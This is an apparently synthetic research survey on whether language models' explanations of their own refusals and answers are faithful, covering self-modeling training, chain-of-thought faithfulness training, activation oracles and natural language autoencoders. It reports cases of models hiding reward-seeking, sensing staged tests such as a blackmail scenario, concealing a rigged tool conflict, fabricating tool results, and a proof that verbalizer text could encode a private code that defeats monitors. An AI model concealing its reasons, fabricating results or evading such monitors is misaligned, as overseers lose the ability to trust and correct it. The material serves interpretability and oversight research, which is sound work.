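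A model can score well by always predicting the most common outcome, without giving this explanation. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, therefore subtract the score of such a simple rule from the model's score. A fair test for refusals would also need many more requests where the role changes the outcome in each direction.

When the model's refusals changed, its explanations changed with them. In one training run, Guo and colleagues included a set of harmful requests paired with blunt refusals, a style Qwen rarely used, and gave no explanations for them. The trained model still explained its current behaviour better than its original behaviour.

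### Rewarding reasoning that helps someone predict the answer

Training can also target the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a method in which the task model answers a question twice, once with a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, and once without it. A second model reads the reasoning from the run with the cue and predicts the answer in the run without it. If the prediction is wrong, the task model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the task model more likely to write reasoning that leads to correct predictions and less likely to write reasoning that misleads the second model.

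In one example, a user said they had eaten the last donut, which their husband was saving for the morning. They asked whether this was wrong and said they didn't think it was. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the act was minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no. When the user's opinion was left out, it answered yes.

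On a set of logic problems, the share of cue-driven answers that a monitor could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. But the training carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. On ordinary variations of a question, without a planted cue, predictions improved by only about two percentage points, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two settings. Qwen3-235B's score for detecting cues while avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. This is discouraging for refusals, since a note that an account looks suspicious is closer to a warning than to a suggested answer.

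In the donut example, the model writes its admission before it answers, so the admission may help cause the answer. If so, the training made the explanation true partly by changing how the model reaches its answer.

### Better access or better-matched talk

A model that has learned to draw on the causes of its answers should be able to explain behaviour it was never trained to explain. Guo and colleagues tested this with nonsense science questions, such as which microphase label belongs to a "sorvian crystal". They trained a model to answer these questions, but trained it to explain only its answers to ordinary ones. It then explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A model that had the same explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance at explaining those answers.

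This is hard to attribute to memorised explanations, because there were none to memorise. It still doesn't show that the model can describe how it reached an answer, because the model could have simulated its answer without the hint and reported the difference.

Broader training has produced less evidence that models can access their own decision-making. Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark with nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, including how often its code would contain a given feature. Even recent models made simple mistakes about themselves. Adding a short misleading statement to a school maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models predicted that their answers would stay the same.

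Reinforcement learning on such questions improved overall scores in three families of open-weight models, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question left out of the training. However, Zeng and colleagues concluded from tests across models that the models had become better at predicting behaviour, and that this wasn't direct evidence of privileged access to its causes. A model can learn which kinds of edit usually change an answer, and what it learns applies to other models too. So training on one narrow kind of cue can tie a model's explanations to its own behaviour, while training on many kinds may mostly teach it how language models behave in general.

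### Changing the behaviour to fit the reasons

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two ways of making a model consistent with what it says about itself. Training can change the model's description to fit its behaviour, as in most of the work above, or the behaviour to fit the description. For example, if a model says it refuses dangerous requests but is actually reacting to the word "lock", developers could teach it to mention the word or try to make its refusals depend on danger.

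*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, September 2026) is relevant to the second option. Kim and Kim note that responses in safety training data usually combine a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") with a reason. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only which parts of the safety responses they kept. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

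| Safety responses in training | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Training on reasons alone greatly reduced mistaken refusals but slightly increased compliance on one set of harmful requests. The model could still decline without using a stock refusal. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it explained how, whereas the model trained on both refusals and reasons apologised and declined.

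Training on the stock phrase seems to make the model more likely to react to single words. Kim and Kim examined which words in 79 harmless requests most affected how the response began. They judged those words relevant to the request's meaning in 78 cases when the model was trained on reasons alone, compared with seven when it was trained on refusals and reasons. They also tested five words, each time adding the stock refusal only to training responses for harmful requests that contained the chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when they attached the refusal to any of the other four words, so most of that drop wasn't specific to "money".

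Kim and Kim didn't ask their models to explain individual refusals, so the study doesn't show that explanations became more faithful. But a model whose refusals depend more on meaning should be right more often when it says it refused because of danger, even if it has no better access to its own processing. If the word "lock" were still the deciding factor in the cabinet case, such a model could cite the risk of theft just as readily, and this training wouldn't have taught it to mention the word.

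## Using other models to read a model's internal state

Suppose the model says it refused the cabinet request because it couldn't confirm the user's rights. A developer could compare that reason with the model's activations when it refused, but a probe detects only a property someone chose in advance. Two newer tools use a second language model to turn activations into ordinary text. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, and a natural language autoencoder describes one without needing a question.

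*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on a model's own account of its internal state, although asking for one would be easier. A model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and combine clues it hadn't combined when it first replied. It may also answer dishonestly. The paper's autoencoder sees one activation at a time, so it has less to draw inferences from. But it is still a language model, and it can make things up too.

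### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four models to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive. Early in the oracle's processing, the researchers take an activation $v_i$ from the model under study, scale it to the size of the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at a placeholder, and add the two:

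$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The oracle has no access to the text that produced $v_i$. It learned from about a million questions with known answers. Some were about a system prompt that had shaped a conversation, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to produce the words just before or after the place the activation came from.

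One test used 20 models fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. Although the oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, it identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing tool that reads a model's internals.

An oracle's guess at a secret word is easy to check, but its explanation of a refusal is not, because there is no verified answer to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks. It answered with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Rewording a question, for example from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to a question about ethical concern, also shifted scores on their tests by about 10%. If a developer asks whether the model refused the cabinet request because of theft, the question already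 contains a plausible answer.

### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder avoids that cue. It has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers record an activation $h$ at one token and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives $h$ where the embedding of a word would normally go, and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
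3. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the same layer, reads only $z$ and produces a vector $\mathrm{AR}(z)$.
4. Training adjusts both parts to bring $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ closer to $h$.

The quantity to minimise is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward when its description leads to a smaller error. To report the result, the researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

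$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models explained 60% to 80%.

The readable English comes from an earlier stage of training, since the loss does not reward readability. In that stage, both parts train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. That stage alone usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

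### Comparing what a model wrote with what its activations suggest

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 and checked their findings by other methods. In the first three cases below, the autoencoder's text includes something the model left out of its reply. The fourth concerns a plan the model hadn't yet carried out.

| Situation | What the model wrote | What the autoencoder's text suggested | Independent check |
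|---|---|---|---|
| A rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491 | "491", with no mention of the conflict | The model had worked out 491 earlier and relied on that | A graph of the model's internal features |
| The user wanted an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones | An even number, with no mention of the reward | The model knew that even numbers earned reward | Steering with an edited description |
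| A staged test gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer | A refusal to blackmail, with no mention of a test | The scenario felt "constructed" | Comparisons across many tests, steering and more realistic prompts |
| The model had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" | A line ending in "rabbit" | The model had planned "rabbit" before starting the line | Steering with an edited description |

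In the tool case, the graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. The model's answer drew more strongly on this early result than on the tool's output. The autoencoder's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the part of the text about the early calculation but doesn't test the part about deception.

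For the couplet, the researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}) \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The edit worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts were odder, and one ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The success rate is modest, and the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

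The experiment on rewards is harder to dismiss in that way. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit contained no number, so it must have affected something that came before the choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it with the public version of the model.

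A model's suspicion that it is being tested can't be checked this directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. A grader that wrongly flags one description in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, so the comparison with ordinary use matters more than the rates themselves. The researchers flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its replies. The rate rose when they steered the model toward the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

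*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. A state that tracks exam-like formatting could produce the same pattern even if the model had no belief about being tested. The steering result doesn't settle this, because if someone adds the idea of a test, a description that then mentions a test may reflect only that addition.

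The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. Across the blackmail evaluation, the model's replies mentioned being tested more often than the autoencoder's text did. Most of the sampled tokens fell outside the few sentences where the model voiced this suspicion, and even the descriptions of tokens near those sentences didn't mention it.

### What good reconstruction rewards

The autoencoder's descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more often true. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the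 same.

Šekrst and Geld explain how a false sentence can survive this training by separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that says what the activation does. For the cabinet refusal, a description could read, "This state responds to words like 'open' and 'lock', and the model is protecting the landlord's property." The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find roughly the right vector. The second part could then be false without making the reconstruction worse, and could even improve it if the wording happens to move the vector in the right direction.

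The researchers' deletion test fits this account. Removing a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, which suggests some pressure toward truth. But removing a false claim related to the passage also hurt more than removing an unrelated one, so a claim can help reconstruction without being true. All of the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, not about the model's reasons, which can't be checked against the text.

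Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves a more general point. Take a verbalizer and swap "harmful" and "harmless" everywhere in its output, then have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. If $\sigma$ is the swap, it cancels out:

$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

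Here $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbalizer. Reconstruction is as good as before, but a person who reads the description now believes the opposite. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean. The proof doesn't show that such a swap is likely, and the first training stage and the penalty both favour ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, which is evidence against a private code.

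An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, raises a more realistic worry. They started an autoencoder with implausible descriptions and trained it as usual. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

### Whose knowledge the text contains

The text may also come from what the reading model already knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two earlier methods, one of which trains a model to answer questions about activations. On a common set of factual questions, that method averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model also scored 64% when it read the original text and saw no activations. With Ministral 8B, reading the original text scored 68%, against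 61% for the method. So high scores on those questions don't show that a method has read anything from the activations.

The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented foods, sports and countries. Neither method recovered any of these facts from its activations. When only the reading model had instead learned about the invented people, the trained method gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, even though the model under study knew none of the answers. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but even the guesses drew on the reading model's own training.

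Newer oracles seem to do better. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs can recover biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, and they credit more varied training data. But the autoencoders' most impressive result may also reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge. An AI agent used one of these autoencoders to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and to hide this. The agent could identify the cause without seeing any training data. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, which had already been trained on made-up documents about a fictional research paper on those biases. It may therefore have drawn on its own training instead of finding the documents' content in the activation. Running it on activations from a Haiku model that had not been trained on the documents would help distinguish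 these two explanations.

Training an oracle on the very model it will inspect can also make it worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained an oracle on each model's activations. These are the results for models that had trained only on the guessing game and would give the user hints:

| Oracle's training activations | Hidden word recovered |
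|---|---|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word in the failing oracles' own activations, but the oracles didn't output it. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word. The oracles may fail because they learn to ignore anything present in every training example, since it never helps them tell one answer from another. The furniture shop's assistant, for example, has a private instruction to answer only questions about the shop's products. If every activation used to train an oracle came from that assistant, the oracle might learn to leave out the instruction that causes the assistant's refusals.

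### Whether the text reveals what caused an answer

A description can be accurate about a conversation and still not help anyone tell a true account of it from a false one. Denamganaï took recorded conversations between people and ChatGPT and ran 96 of them through Qwen2.5-7B and 93 through Gemma 3 12B to get activations. A language model wrote short true statements about each conversation, then made up to eight false versions of each statement by changing one or two claims. Another model tried to rank the true statement above the false ones using only the autoencoder's text. Since the wording of the statements can give away the answer, the score counts only the improvement over a run with text from the wrong conversation:

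$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score with the wrong text}}{1 - \text{score with the wrong text}}$$

For Qwen, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12%, and for Gemma the gain was about 25%. With the transcript, the gain was 92% to 100%. The autoencoder's text was much better at showing which conversation it came from, with a score of 0.857 when the false options described other conversations. An activation oracle's text gave a gain of 19% for Gemma, but the oracle received only the request "Describe this text", and a more specific question might have produced a larger gain.

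Readers can't tell from the transcript whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, so a tool that reads activations could be more useful for this question. Denamganaï ran the model with and without the hint to determine whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Reading those descriptions improved a judge's performance by at most 8%.

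Anthropic researchers and fellows got a similar result with behaviour nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd responses and tested what would change them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an oracle, an autoencoder or sparse features didn't improve its predictions, even after another Claude model spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

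The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but it almost never connected them. It explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The researchers also found that Opus could guess the causes in four of the published case studies, including the rigged tool and the rhyme, from a description of the behaviour alone. The people who wrote those descriptions already knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally included helpful details. Even so, the case studies are weak evidence that the tool finds causes an outsider would miss.

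In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify things such as the native language of an essay's author. The model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. So the descriptions can reveal information that the model represents but can't report when asked.

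The researchers also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of those moments included phrases like "mock license records", while descriptions of honest transcripts suggested fabrication only about 1% of the time. A check on a model's account of itself should do something close to this. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the autoencoder.

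More training didn't reliably help. All scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the score for detecting a misleading hint stopped improving, and the scores for describing how the model had solved a maths problem and for dating a passage of prose fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have changed an answer. Denamganaï's probe result is evidence against this for at least some hints, because the information was in the activations but missing from the text.

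Using a judge to reward true claims during a short final stage of training made the descriptions more accurate, but using a similar reward throughout training made them vague. The researchers also instructed the judge to ignore claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. This training could therefore make a description more accurate about the office, the cabinet and the missing key without making it any more accurate about the reason for the refusal.

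### Reading the cabinet refusal

An autoencoder could still suggest causes of the cabinet refusal that the model didn't mention. Suppose the model says it refused because it couldn't confirm the user's rights, but the descriptions from the word "lock" through the start of the refusal repeatedly mention burglary and never ownership. The developer could then test concern about burglary as a second explanation. The lack of any mention of ownership is weak evidence against the model's stated reason, because descriptions from Denamganaï's autoencoders also omitted hints that had caused answers.

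Šekrst and Geld propose a test that the autoencoder makes fairly easy to run. The developer would change "burglary" to "office maintenance" in the description, pass both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. If the vectors are nearly the same, good reconstruction does not support the part of the description about burglary. If they differ and steering makes the model help, the state probably contributed to the refusal. An edit to an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the cabinet, should have much less effect at the same steering strength.

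The test would still leave some doubt about the word "burglary", because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model that refused. Both learned from the same text that locks go with theft, so the verbalizer may write that familiar explanation just as the model would. The developer should therefore also run the verbalizer on a request about opening a locked desk that the model agrees to help with. If the descriptions mention burglary just as often there, the word doesn't explain why the model refused to help with the cabinet.
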